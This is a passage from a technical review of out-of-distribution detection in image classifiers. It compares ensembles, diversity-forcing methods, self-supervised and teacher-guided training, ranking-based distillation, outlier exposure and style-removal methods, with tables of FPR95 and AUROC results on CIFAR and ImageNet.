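4. Match the two sets of features by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one set of points onto the other. The result is a coupling matrix $P$, whose entries give the weight that moves from each image in one set to each image in the other.
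5. Measure how much of the weight ends up on the same image.

For $n$ test images, the index is

$$\text{SCI} = \frac{n}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(P_{\text{top-}k}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{top-}k}$ keeps the top $k$ entries and the trace adds up those on the diagonal, which pair an image with itself. The index is 1 if the images all match themselves and 0 if none do. Matching only the right class wouldn't produce a high value, because each CIFAR-10 class has a thousand test images.

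Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with three objectives: cross-entropy, supervised contrastive learning and SimCLR. SimCLR uses no labels and pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image. Pairs of networks trained with the same objective had an index of 0.83 to 0.88, while pairs trained with different objectives had 0.09 to 0.21. The index also stayed high when the two networks were trained on different samples, each containing 80% of the images.

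But a high index doesn't mean that two networks give the same weight to the same cues. Suppose one network's features are $(\text{head},\ 0.01 \times \text{body})$ and another's are $(0.01 \times \text{head},\ \text{body})$. Rescaling the two coordinates turns one into the other, so the index would be 1, but plain distance depends almost entirely on the head in the first network and on the body in the second. An ensemble could therefore benefit from both cues even if the index between its networks is close to 1.

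Mahalanobis distance offers a further check because it doesn't change under reversible linear transformations of the features, including such rescaling. If networks trained from different random starts differed only by a transformation of this kind, Mahalanobis distance would detect OOD inputs equally well in all of them.

An ensemble of independent networks doesn't do the same job, but its members can differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds. Their accuracies were all between 74.2% and 74.5%, but with Mahalanobis distance, AUROC on textures ranged from 58.3% to 75.5%. Xu and colleagues measured different networks, and Mahalanobis distance can magnify small differences in directions where the features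 hardly vary. Still, the result suggests that independent networks learn only approximately the same features in different coordinates, and that the differences can matter for detection.

Fang and colleagues describe the differences in terms of loss landscapes, which show how the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. All the networks were in low-loss regions for ID images, but their losses on OOD images differed widely. OOD images have no correct label, so the detection results are easier to interpret than the losses. On iNaturalist, FPR95 ranged from 55.7% to 61.0% for softmax and from 52.9% to 60.9% for the energy score. For RankFeat, a detector that removes the dominant component of the features, it ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. RankFeat did much better than the energy score on one network and much worse on another, so a comparison based on a single training run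 can favor the wrong detector.

They then averaged the logits or features of several networks, depending on what the detector reads. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the four OOD datasets:

| Detector | One network | Four networks | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (MSP) | 67.0 | 63.9 | 3.0 |
| ODIN | 57.2 | 52.8 | 4.3 |
| Energy | 56.2 | 50.7 | 5.6 |
| GradNorm | 71.7 | 67.2 | 4.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.4 | 71.8 | 6.6 |
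| RankFeat | 55.4 | 37.7 | 17.7 |

All six detectors improved. Fang and colleagues conclude that ensembles help feature-based detectors more than logit-based ones, because features contain richer information. But that conclusion rests mainly on RankFeat, since Mahalanobis distance gained only one point more than the energy score. Results also varied less between ensembles than between single networks, partly because any two ensembles of four networks chosen from the same five have at least three in common.

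### More networks, or one larger network?

An ensemble has more parameters than one of its members, which might explain its advantage. Xu and colleagues cite Abe and colleagues (2022), who found that a deep ensemble was no better at OOD detection than a single network similar in size to the whole ensemble. In their own test, using nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10, a single ResNet-62 did better than an ensemble of three ResNet-18s with about as many parameters, with an average FPR95 of 23.8% compared with 27.8%.

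Fang and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where an ensemble of three DenseNet-121s did better than one ResNet-50 with most detectors. The ensemble has slightly fewer parameters, but its average FPR95 with the energy score was 51.3%, compared with 57.9% for the ResNet-50. GradNorm, which uses gradients, generally worked better with the single ResNet-50. Neither comparison isolates the effect of parameter count, because ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have different architectures, and a ResNet-62 is deeper than a ResNet-18.

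### Mixing training objectives

If networks trained with the same objective tend to learn the same features, different objectives should help. Xu and colleagues tested this by averaging the features of three ResNet-18s, one for each of their objectives. With nearest-neighbour distance and CIFAR-10 as the training set, FPR95 was:

| Networks | Average of five far OOD sets | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
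| One, cross-entropy | 30.8 | 56.8 |
| Three, cross-entropy | 27.8 | 53.4 |
| One, supervised contrastive | 11.1 | 37.4 |
| Three, supervised contrastive | 9.3 | 36.7 |
| Three, one per objective | 5.6 | 23.4 |

The figure of 9.3 is the average of the five individual results, although the paper prints 10.3.

A single supervised contrastive network provides most of the mixed ensemble's large gain over three cross-entropy networks, so three supervised contrastive networks are a fairer baseline. Compared with them, the mixed ensemble lowered FPR95 by about 4 points on the far sets and by 13 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is more interesting because CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in its classes, and three networks trained with the same objective hardly improved on one.

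Pairs of networks give similar evidence. On the far sets, a pair of supervised contrastive networks had an FPR95 of 12.3%. Replacing one of them with a cross-entropy network lowered it to 9.4%, even though the cross-entropy network is much worse on its own.

The pattern was similar but weaker on ImageNet. Average FPR95 was 46.4% for three cross-entropy networks, 35.7% for three supervised contrastive ones and 30.7% for the mixture. The mixture did worse than the three supervised contrastive networks on one of the four OOD datasets, a collection of scenes.

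The extra computation can be avoided after training. When Xu and colleagues trained a single ResNet-18 to imitate the mixed CIFAR-10 ensemble, its FPR95 on the far sets was 8.2%, better than that of three supervised contrastive networks, though it was a third of their size. These results strongly support learning different features, but they come from changing what the networks are trained to do, and independent random starts improved detection much less.

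### Is disagreement a good OOD score?

Xia and Bouganis tested disagreement directly. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine OOD datasets, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and noise. The averages were:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 86.0 | 62.1 |
| Total entropy, ensemble | 88.2 | 58.0 |
| Average entropy, ensemble | 88.1 | 57.5 |
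| Disagreement, ensemble | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| Energy, one network | 88.6 | 47.7 |
| Average energy, ensemble | 90.2 | 43.4 |

Disagreement did worse than the entropy of one network, accepting 90% of the OOD images on iNaturalist compared with 59%. Adding disagreement to average entropy, which gives total entropy, made almost no difference. Choosing a better score mattered more than adding networks, since one network with the energy score beat five networks with any of the entropy scores.

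The last row of the first table shows why disagreement fails. The two networks are both unsure and lean slightly in opposite directions, so their disagreement is only 0.029 bits, although total entropy is at its maximum. Networks can't disagree strongly unless they are individually confident. Many OOD images make every member unsure, so disagreement misses images that ordinary entropy detects.

Disagreement did best on one dataset, ImageNet-O, whose images fool classifiers into confident predictions, such as labeling an unfamiliar object as a dog. Disagreement may therefore be a poor general score but useful for detecting the confident errors that motivated Zhao and Cao, which average entropy can't catch.

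Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler reason why ensembles help. Each network's score works as an OOD detector with some errors of its own, and averaging the scores cancels part of those errors. Suppose familiar images have an average score of 10 and OOD images 8, and each network's scores follow a bell curve around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. A single network then has an AUROC of 76%.

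The benefit of averaging depends on how much the networks' errors overlap. Xu and colleagues use the standard formula, in which averaging $M$ networks multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, five networks raise the AUROC in this example from 76% to 94%. If the correlation is 0.8, they raise it only to 78%. The rise from 88.6% to 90.2% for the energy score looks more like the second case, though real scores needn't follow bell curves.

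None of this requires the networks to use different parts of the image. Five networks that all recognise dogs by the head can still make different errors about blurred heads. Xia and Bouganis also argue mathematically that an averaged detector has a log loss no higher than the average log loss of its members. This holds even for five identical networks, where the two losses are equal, so it doesn't explain where useful differences come from.

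### Forcing the members to differ

Two networks can differ in their predictions or in their features, and a difference in one doesn't guarantee a difference in the other. Zhao and Cao want different features that lead to the same predictions on familiar images. Methods that force diversity vary in whether they encourage different predictions or different features, and on which images.

Rame and Cord want ensemble members "to predict the same thing, but for different reasons", so they penalize information that the members' features share beyond the label. They estimate this information with a third, smaller network called a discriminator. It receives pairs of feature vectors, one from each member, and learns to distinguish pairs that came from the same image from pairs that came from two different images of the same class. If it succeeds, the members' features must share something beyond the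 class, such as a detail in the background. The members then train to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.

On CIFAR-100, five ResNet-32s trained this way were as accurate as seven independent ones. Rame and Cord also report better OOD detection. But their full objective also penalises whatever each network keeps about the image beyond its label. In the toy dataset of cats and dogs, a network that kept the body as well as the head would be penalised for its 0.469 superfluous bits, so the objective is best met when both networks keep only the head. The objective may therefore produce better classifiers without keeping the evidence of a mismatch.

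*Agree to Disagree* works on predictions instead. For each OOD image used in training, let $\hat y$ be the class that one member predicts, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the two members give it. The loss is

$$-\log\left[\,p(1-q) + q(1-p)\,\right]$$

"Agree to Disagree" describes an ensemble whose members are trained to agree on the labeled training data and disagree on unlabeled out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For two members that give the same class probabilities p₁ and p₂, the disagreement loss is −log(p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)). If both give it 0.95, the loss is 2.35. If the second member lowers its probability to 0.05, the loss drops to 0.10. The paper reports better OOD detection and less reliance on misleading cues.

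The method needs a suitable set of OOD images, and comparing every pair of members takes more computation as the ensemble grows. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoid both problems. They apply the same disagreement loss to the training images but give more weight to harder images. The weight of an image is its loss divided by the square of the average loss in the batch, so it stays low early in training, when every image is hard. They compare only one random pair of members per batch. To save more computation, all members share a frozen transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and only the last two layers differ.

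Their detection score adds up, over all classes, the highest probability that any member gives to that class:

$$\text{PDS} = \sum_c \max_m p_c^{(m)}$$

The published formula also divides by the number of classes, which doesn't affect the ranking. Two networks that give 0.95 to different classes score 1.9, while two that agree score 1. If every member is completely certain, the score is simply the number of different answers. The table shows the average number of different answers from five members, for familiar ImageNet photographs and for OpenImages photographs of other classes:

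| Ensemble | Familiar images | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| *Agree to Disagree* | 1.11 | 1.91 |
| Scalable diversification | 1.36 | 4.11 |

A detector needs this pattern of agreement on familiar images and disagreement on new classes. Rubinstein and colleagues report that the score beats many earlier detectors. However, the table these figures come from uses the version of the ensemble that best detected each kind of shift, so it favours the method.

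The diversity was much less useful in the version selected for detecting corrupted images, such as blurred ones. Its five members gave five different answers for practically every familiar photograph. At most one of the five can be right, so the members' average accuracy can't have been much above 20%. The disagreement score still rose on corrupted images, from 3.98 to 4.16 for mild corruption and 4.46 for severe corruption, but the members were too inaccurate to be usable classifiers.

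Less extreme versions improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. A single network was 37.9% accurate, 50 independently trained members reached 38.8%, and an average of 50 diversified members reached 50.6%. Arbitrary disagreement wouldn't produce that gain, so the diversified members found useful extra cues. But all the members share the same frozen layers, so those cues must already have been in the layers' output. The method makes the members use more of the existing information, but it can't recover what the shared layers discarded.

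### Does disagreement shrink as data grow?

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because both kinds of uncertainty it measures concern which known label is right, not whether the input is out-of-distribution. In the entropy formula, average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. Disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to know which model is correct.

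Their main argument is about a model trained on unlimited ID data. They say that only one setting of its parameters remains plausible, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes. If epistemic uncertainty were the right measure for OOD detection, no input could be OOD for this model, which is absurd.

They illustrate this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. A ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet supplies the features, and only the weights of the final linear layer are uncertain. They approximate the distribution of plausible weights with a bell curve (a Laplace approximation). As the training set grows, the curve narrows, and detection gets worse until it is about as good as a single ordinary network's.

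This experiment doesn't test a deep ensemble. With fixed features and a linear layer, training has essentially one best solution, and more data helps find it more precisely. The members of a deep ensemble learn their own features, and several different solutions may fit the data equally well. If the head and the body match in every training image, even a billion images can't establish whether the head or the body defines a dog. Both rules remain plausible, but they give different labels to an animal with a dog's head and a cat's body.

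The objection is much stronger for weakly label-related features. In the toy dataset, each training image provides an average of 0.469 bits of evidence for a model that predicts from the head alone over one that gives the probabilities the body justifies. If the two models start equally plausible, after 100 images the odds are around $2^{46.9}$, or 130 trillion, to one in favour of the head model. A method that weights models by how well they explain the labels will therefore soon ignore the body. A deep ensemble doesn't calculate these odds, but it also has no mechanism to preserve the weaker cue.

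Results from larger datasets don't show the benefit of ensembles disappearing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the softmax score of one network with that of five averaged networks:

| Training set | Training images | Images per class | AUROC, one → five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet dogs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 88.5 → 89.0 |
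| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 89.9 → 93.7 |
| CelebA faces | 153,800 | 15 | 71.7 → 74.5 |
| MS-1M faces | 2,923,600 | 45 | 60.0 → 63.0 |

The gain on nearly three million faces was about as large as on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. But the face datasets have thousands of classes, so they have far fewer images per class, and their OOD images are blurred or low-quality faces instead of new classes. The scores also average the networks' probabilities and don't measure disagreement separately. The five ImageNet networks that Fang and colleagues trained on 1.28 million images are better evidence that networks trained on a large dataset can still differ substantially. A proper test would be to train ensembles on increasingly large samples of one dataset and measure the disagreement within each ensemble on the same OOD images.

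The other half of the objection doesn't depend on the amount of data. When cats are the only animals in the training data, as in the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, five networks might recognise them by different cues, such as fur, legs or eyes. All five could still label a dog as a cat, because a dog has all of those cues.

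## How else can a network learn what its labels do not require?

Networks trained on the same labels can all fail to learn the same cue, because predicting the labels doesn't require it. Changing the training target addresses this more directly than adding networks. The simplest change is to add a second task whose answers come from the images themselves, an approach called self-supervised learning.

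### Auxiliary tasks

An early example is rotation prediction, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues added to ordinary training in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). The training program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random, and the network predicts both the angle and the class. Because the angle is independent of the class, the features must hold two more bits of information. For a network that classifies cats and dogs, this raises the minimum from one bit to three.

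However, those two bits describe only the rotation, so any benefit has to come from the features the network learns in order to predict it. These need not include the animal's body, since a dog's head alone shows which way up a photograph is. Rotation prediction would probably teach a network little about satellite images, which look natural at any angle.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that self-supervision greatly improved the detection of inputs close to the training distribution (near-OOD inputs). The improvement was greatest on ImageNet, where larger images allowed a more complex self-supervised task. Zhang and colleagues later found that rotation prediction gave almost no benefit for near-OOD inputs on ImageNet, so the earlier result may not carry over to other tasks and baselines.

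Ahmed and Courville had a different reason for using auxiliary tasks. In *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), they argued that a detector should flag new classes and tolerate other changes, so they wanted features that better separate kinds of object. They tested how well a linear classifier could separate object categories, and found that detection and classification improved together. They also describe a case in which extra features may not be enough. A network trained only on lions and tigers should be evenly split between the two when shown a liger, which has traits of both.

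Contrastive training, as in SimCLR, teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image without labels. The network may have to pick out one image from 256, which takes up to eight bits of information, so its features have to record much more than the class. They can include the body, but they tend to lose whatever the alterations change, such as colour. Winkens and colleagues proposed contrastive training for OOD detection in 2020, and *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) examined its strengths and weaknesses.

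Supervised contrastive learning removes most of the pressure to learn features that the labels do not require, since a network can minimize the loss by mapping every dog image to the same point, as in neural collapse.

Masked-image training hides parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them. To fill in a hidden body from a visible head, the network has to learn which bodies go with which heads. A detector needs the same knowledge to recognize that a dog-like head is on the wrong body. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) reports that a detector built this way outperformed earlier methods in four settings, including detection of inputs close to the training data, without using OOD examples. *MOODv2* (2024) continued the approach. But masked-image models are usually pretrained on large general collections, so some of the gain may come from the additional images.

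### Teacher-guided training

None of these tasks targets the information that training for labels discards. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues introduced teacher-guided training, which tries to target this information by using a frozen DINOv2 network as the teacher. As on Domain Bench, the teacher alone is poor at detecting unseen classes from the training domain. For colon tissue, its AUROC on unseen tissue types was only 28.6%, so it usually rated them as more familiar than the types in the training set. Features learned without labels can overlook the classes altogether, a problem known as label blindness.

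The method uses the teacher only while training a second network, the student:

1. Pass each training image $x$ through the teacher to get a feature vector $u(x)$.
2. Find the teacher's average vector for each class, $\mu_c$, and for all the training images, $\mu$. The differences $\mu_c-\mu$ form the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Remove the directions that separate the class averages. With a small constant $\epsilon$ for numerical stability, the remainder is

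$$r(x) = (I-P)\,(u(x)-\mu), \qquad P = U(U^\top U+\epsilon I)^{-1}U^\top$$

4. Attach a small auxiliary network $h$ to the student's penultimate features $z$, and train it to predict the direction of $r(x)$ while the student learns the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\left(h(z),\,r(x)\right)\right]$$

5. Discard the teacher and the auxiliary network, and apply any post-hoc detector to the student.

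The toy dataset of cats and dogs shows which features this forces the student to learn. Suppose the teacher records the head and body as 1 if they are dog-like and −1 if they are cat-like, and the medium as 1 for every photograph. Bodies match heads 90% of the time, so the average dog is (1, 0.8, 1), the average cat is (−1, −0.8, 1) and the overall average is (0, 0, 1). The remainders are:

| Animal | Teacher's features minus the average | Remainder $r(x)$ | Direction of $r(x)$ |
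|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (1, 1, 0) | (−0.10, 0.12, 0) | (−0.62, 0.78, 0) |
| Cat with a dog-like body | (−1, 1, 0) | (−0.88, 1.10, 0) | (−0.62, 0.78, 0) |
| Typical cat | (−1, −1, 0) | (0.10, −0.12, 0) | (0.62, −0.78, 0) |
| Dog with a cat-like body | (1, −1, 0) | (0.88, −1.10, 0) | (0.62, −0.78, 0) |

The direction depends only on the body, so to predict it, the student has to learn the weakly label-related feature, which it does not need for its labels. With both the body and the head, the student keeps all 1.469 bits.

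Subtracting the overall average removes any property that every training image shares, including the medium. What Yang and colleagues call domain information therefore can't include these properties, and any improvement on pictures from other domains must be indirect. For example, features that record differences among dogs may also respond unusually to a handwritten digit.

### Did it improve detection?

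Yang and colleagues tested the method on the eight narrow datasets whose feature variance they had measured. They treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of ID images flagged by mistake. The averages for a ResNet-50 before and after adding the teacher's guidance were:

| Detector | Out-of-domain FPR95 | In-domain FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 → 13.94 | 70.12 → 59.07 |
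| ViM | 26.43 → 15.65 | 70.12 → 60.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98 → 22.71 | 70.28 → 68.39 |
| Energy | 52.69 → 41.73 | 73.92 → 67.48 |
| Softmax (MSP) | 51.31 → 42.18 | 73.01 → 66.72 |
| Mahalanobis in the frozen teacher | 1.09 | 81.21 |

Every average improved, but the Mahalanobis averages are doubtful because they don't match the paper's separate results for the eight datasets. Averaging those results gives a fall from 22.5% to 15.6% out of domain and from 68.4% to 63.2% in domain, so the improvements are about 7 and 5 points instead of 12 and 11. The nearest-neighbour averages do match, and they show a large improvement out of domain and a very small one in domain.

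In-domain detection is still poor. Even at 59%, a detector would reject more than half of the familiar images to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues call the problem largely unsolved.

They attribute the gains to a higher effective rank, meaning that the student's features spread over more directions. The results for each dataset, with Mahalanobis distance as the detector, allow a check:

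| Training data | Effective rank | Out-of-domain FPR95 | In-domain FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 5.2 → 12.1 | 12.7 → 0.7 | 40.6 → 26.4 |
| Kidney tissue | 5.3 → 9.9 | 3.7 → 0.9 | 91.3 → 93.5 |
| Satellite images | 8.1 → 15.9 | 13.7 → 1.8 | 51.4 → 43.5 |
| Fashion | 6.2 → 18.0 | 6.3 → 2.7 | 75.5 → 64.4 |
| Food | 65.3 → 117.1 | 52.2 → 35.2 | 76.8 → 74.4 |
| Rocks | 307.9 → 389.3 | 46.5 → 33.9 | 83.5 → 83.9 |
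| Yoga poses | 4.5 → 47.0 | 30.2 → 31.7 | 70.7 → 66.1 |
| Waste | 79.0 → 64.9 | 14.5 → 17.9 | 57.5 → 53.2 |

Effective rank rose on seven datasets, and out-of-domain detection improved on six of those, but larger rises in rank did not reliably bring larger improvements. For yoga poses, rank increased tenfold and detection did not improve, while for colon tissue, rank rose by seven and FPR95 fell from 12.7% to 0.7%. The paper says that detection improves in proportion to rank, but its supporting chart omits three datasets, including yoga and waste. Results for those two also varied widely between class splits, so their small increases in FPR95 are weak evidence that detection got worse.

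The extra directions made some detectors worse. On fashion images, softmax's out-of-domain FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 53.7%, although the Mahalanobis distance detector improved. Classification accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks and from 52.9% to 57.8% on food, but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses.

Supervised contrastive learning was a much less reliable remedy. With nearest-neighbour distance, its out-of-domain FPR95 was 44.4%, worse than the 35.0% for cross-entropy, although its in-domain FPR95 was better (64.7% against 70.3%). On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found that a supervised contrastive network did far better than a cross-entropy one. The narrow training data in *Domain Feature Collapse* may explain the difference, but so may pretraining, because only its cross-entropy network started with ImageNet features.

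Yang and colleagues also used a second DINOv2 as the student. Fine-tuning it on narrow data gradually lowered its effective rank. Its out-of-domain FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance was then 22.3%, compared with 1.1% for the frozen original. Adding the teacher's guidance reduced the student's figure only to 21.5%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the student had little to learn from a teacher so similar to itself. But the student had lost something that the teacher still had, and the guidance didn't preserve it. Subtracting the overall average may have caused this, because the student can predict every remainder correctly without keeping the properties common to all its training images.

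The experiments vary the strength of the guidance but lack an important control: a student that copies the teacher's features with the class directions left in. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether removing those directions matters or whether any guidance from DINOv2 would work as well.

The best strength $\lambda$ also depends on the detector. For satellite images, SCALE's out-of-domain FPR95 rose from 10.2% at $\lambda=1$ to 24.5% at $\lambda=2$, while ReAct's fell from 28.7% to 14.6%. So choosing $\lambda$ for a new application would require some idea of the OOD inputs.

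### The ranking of the wrong answers

A label-trained network can also serve as a teacher, without any outside data. When it classifies a photograph as a dog, it still gives small probabilities to the other classes, and wolf should usually rank above truck. If an image is classified as a dog but has an unusually low score for wolf, it may be out-of-distribution.

Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Shadows*, use these rankings in training. Ordinary knowledge distillation trains a student to match a teacher's probabilities, and in self-distillation the two have the same architecture. But a confident teacher gives the wrong classes so little probability that their order barely affects the loss. The new method, PL-KD, makes the order matter more:

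1. Draw a class at random according to the teacher's probabilities.
2. Remove that class and rescale the remaining probabilities of both networks so that they add up to one.
3. Repeat until the classes are in a complete ranking $\pi$, and add up the distillation losses from every stage.

In symbols, if $\pi_{<i}$ is the set of classes removed before stage $i$, the loss over $L$ classes is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL-KD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\ell_{\text{KD}}\left(p^{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid\pi_{<i}),\;p^{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid\pi_{<i})\right)$$

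Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.99 to dog, 0.007 to wolf, 0.002 to cat and 0.001 to truck, and the student swaps the values for wolf and cat. In ordinary distillation, this mistake adds 0.006 to the loss. If we remove dog and rescale the other probabilities to sum to 1, the same mistake adds 0.63, about a hundred times as much.

An earlier ranking method, RankOOD, gave every image of a class the same target ranking. PL-KD uses the teacher's probabilities for each image, so two images of the same class, such as an Afghan hound and a poodle, can have different target rankings.

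Denipitiyage and colleagues also offer a theory of why the wrong answers help. In their model, an image of a dog contains features specific to dogs, background features, and traits that dogs share with related classes such as wolves. An OOD input contains a weaker version of the features specific to one class and none of the shared traits. Such an input resembles Zhao and Cao's object with a dog-like head and no dog-like body.

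For a linear classifier trained with squared error and weight decay, they calculate the average logits exactly. Let $K$ measure the similarity between class means, let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $b$ be a positive constant. Then

$$\text{ID: } F e_y, \qquad \text{OOD: } b\,(I-F)\,e_y, \qquad F=(L I+K)^{-1}K$$

Take three classes, dog, wolf and truck, with 6 on the diagonal of $K$, 3 for the similarity of dogs and wolves, and 0 elsewhere. With $b=0.8$, the average logits are:

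| Input | Dog | Wolf | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dog | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0 |
| OOD input with features specific to dogs | 0.300 | −0.100 | 0 |

The network ranks wolf above truck for a real dog, but below truck for the out-of-distribution input. To avoid labelling dogs as wolves, it has to lower the wolf logit when dog-specific features are present. In a real dog, the traits shared with wolves offset this reduction, but the out-of-distribution input lacks those traits.

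So the scores a label-trained classifier gives to the classes it didn't choose can contain evidence that the body is missing. The model works much better for inputs like the dog-headed object than for an unseen coyote, because the coyote has all the traits that dogs and wolves share.

According to the theory, the difference between wolf and truck may be small compared with the noise, and self-distillation makes it easier to detect. But in the linear model, the student's logits are a fixed mixture of the teacher's, so distillation adds no information. It only makes the existing difference easier for a simple score to use.

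The experiments used ResNet-18s and a score called LogitGap, the largest logit minus the average of the others. FPR95 here has its usual meaning, the share of OOD inputs accepted:

| Training | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.3 / 41.7 | 54.7 / 55.2 | 54.8 / 32.9 |
| RankOOD | 36.4 / 23.6 | 59.5 / 58.2 | 54.2 / 31.3 |
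| Self-distillation | 31.3 / 20.0 | 54.5 / 53.8 | 54.2 / 28.7 |
| PL-KD | 30.1 / 19.1 | 53.1 / 53.0 | 51.6 / 29.1 |

PL-KD halves FPR95 on CIFAR-10, but ordinary self-distillation accounts for nearly all of that improvement. Taking the ranking into account adds about one point. On the other two training sets, all the gains over cross-entropy are modest. LogitNorm, which needs no teacher, reaches an FPR95 of 29.8% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, and combining it with PL-KD lowers this to 27.8%.

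The theory doesn't explain the large CIFAR-10 gain either. LogitGap ignores the order of the wrong answers and averages the differences between the top logit and each of the others. In the linear model, distillation barely changes how useful each of these differences is. Something the linear model leaves out, such as a change in the student's features, probably produced most of the improvement.

PL-KD's reported advantage in accuracy is also uncertain. Its largest gain over RankOOD, 5.3 points on CIFAR-100, is measured against a RankOOD accuracy of 72.3%. Another table in the paper gives RankOOD's accuracy on the same dataset as 77.3%, which would reduce the gain to 0.3 points.

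### Faint familiar features in outliers

In outlier exposure, a network also trains on images known to be outside the ID classes, and learns to give every class equal probability for them. Lei, Ji and Liu (2025) object in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that outliers often resemble some classes slightly. They build on Allen-Zhu and Li's model, in which a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes. Lei and colleagues call such a faint resemblance a minor feature, and assume that OOD inputs consist of minor features and noise.

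The MVOL method caps the high probabilities without forcing them all to be equal. For example, a three-class network might give an outlier the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Outlier exposure uses one third as the target for each class, while MVOL with a cap of 0.2 uses targets of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. This reduces the gradient on the largest logit from 0.27 to 0.10 and the upward push on the smallest from 0.23 to 0.05, so training does less to raise a score that reflects only noise.

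With the largest logit as the detection score, average FPR95 was:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 41.7 | 73.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.1 | 46.2 |
| MVOL | 3.3 | 43.0 |

The 300,000 outlier images account for most of the improvement. MVOL is more clearly useful when the outlier collection accidentally includes familiar classes. In a test on half of CIFAR-10, where such images made up 30% of the outlier set, MVOL had an FPR95 of 20.7%, compared with 37.7% for outlier exposure.

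Minor features differ from weakly label-related features such as a dog's body, which can be strong evidence for the animal's own class. Lei and colleagues' model also excludes the case that motivated Zhao and Cao, an OOD input with a fully dog-like head. Denipitiyage and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that each OOD input has the specific features of one class. Real OOD inputs probably include both kinds.

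Lei and colleagues also trained single networks to match an ensemble's probabilities, which in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory teaches a network the cues that individual members missed. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.0%, but without outlier images FPR95 barely changed, from 73.2% to 72.7%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 41.7% to 38.6%. In Denipitiyage and colleagues' tests, self-distillation cut far-OOD FPR95 from the same 41.7% to 20.1%, using the same detection score. The networks, OOD datasets and training settings all differ, so the cause of this gap is unclear, but matching a teacher's probabilities evidently doesn't guarantee much better detection.

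### Training a network to ignore style

In *Out-of-distribution detection with non-semantic exploration*, Fang, Lu and Zhang (2025) try to remove misleading features instead of adding useful ones. Suppose most cats in a training set are photographed indoors and most dogs in a park. A network that relies on the background may then accept a photograph of a person indoors as a cat.

The method uses a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Each wave's strength, or amplitude, mostly affects style, such as contrast and texture, while its position, or phase, carries much of the information about shape. For each training image, the method keeps the phases and mixes the amplitudes with those of nine other images. It adjusts the mixture in ten steps to make the image as hard as possible to classify, then trains the network on both the original and the altered version.

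With the energy score on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell from 55.5% to 40.7%. Much of this came from house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 71.1% to 21.7%. On CIFAR-100 images, it fell only from 57.8% to 56.1%. When CIFAR-100 was the training set, average FPR95 fell from 82.2% to 78.5%, but AUROC on handwritten digits worsened from 75.8% to 70.3%.

Training a network to ignore style improved detection, so label-independent information does not always help. One explanation is that style is easy to learn. When it becomes unreliable, the network has to use shape, which Hermann and Lampinen found harder to learn than colour. Removing one kind of feature may therefore lead a network to learn another that it would have neglected. The method is less suited to the indoor cats, however, because mixing amplitudes changes the look of a room but leaves the outlines of the furniture largely intact.

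### What each method adds, and at what cost

The approaches differ in the features they encourage and in what they require:

| Method | Features it encourages | Extra data or models | Extra training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | orientation (label-independent) and the cues that reveal it | none | rotated copies of the images |
| Contrastive training without labels | details that identify an image, of both kinds | none | pairs of altered images, often in large batches |
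| Masked-image training | relations between parts, of both kinds | usually a large unlabelled image collection | a long pretraining stage |
| Teacher-guided training | differences within classes, of both kinds | a pretrained DINOv2 | one pass through the teacher per image |
| PL-KD | resemblance to other classes (weakly label-related) | none | a second training run |
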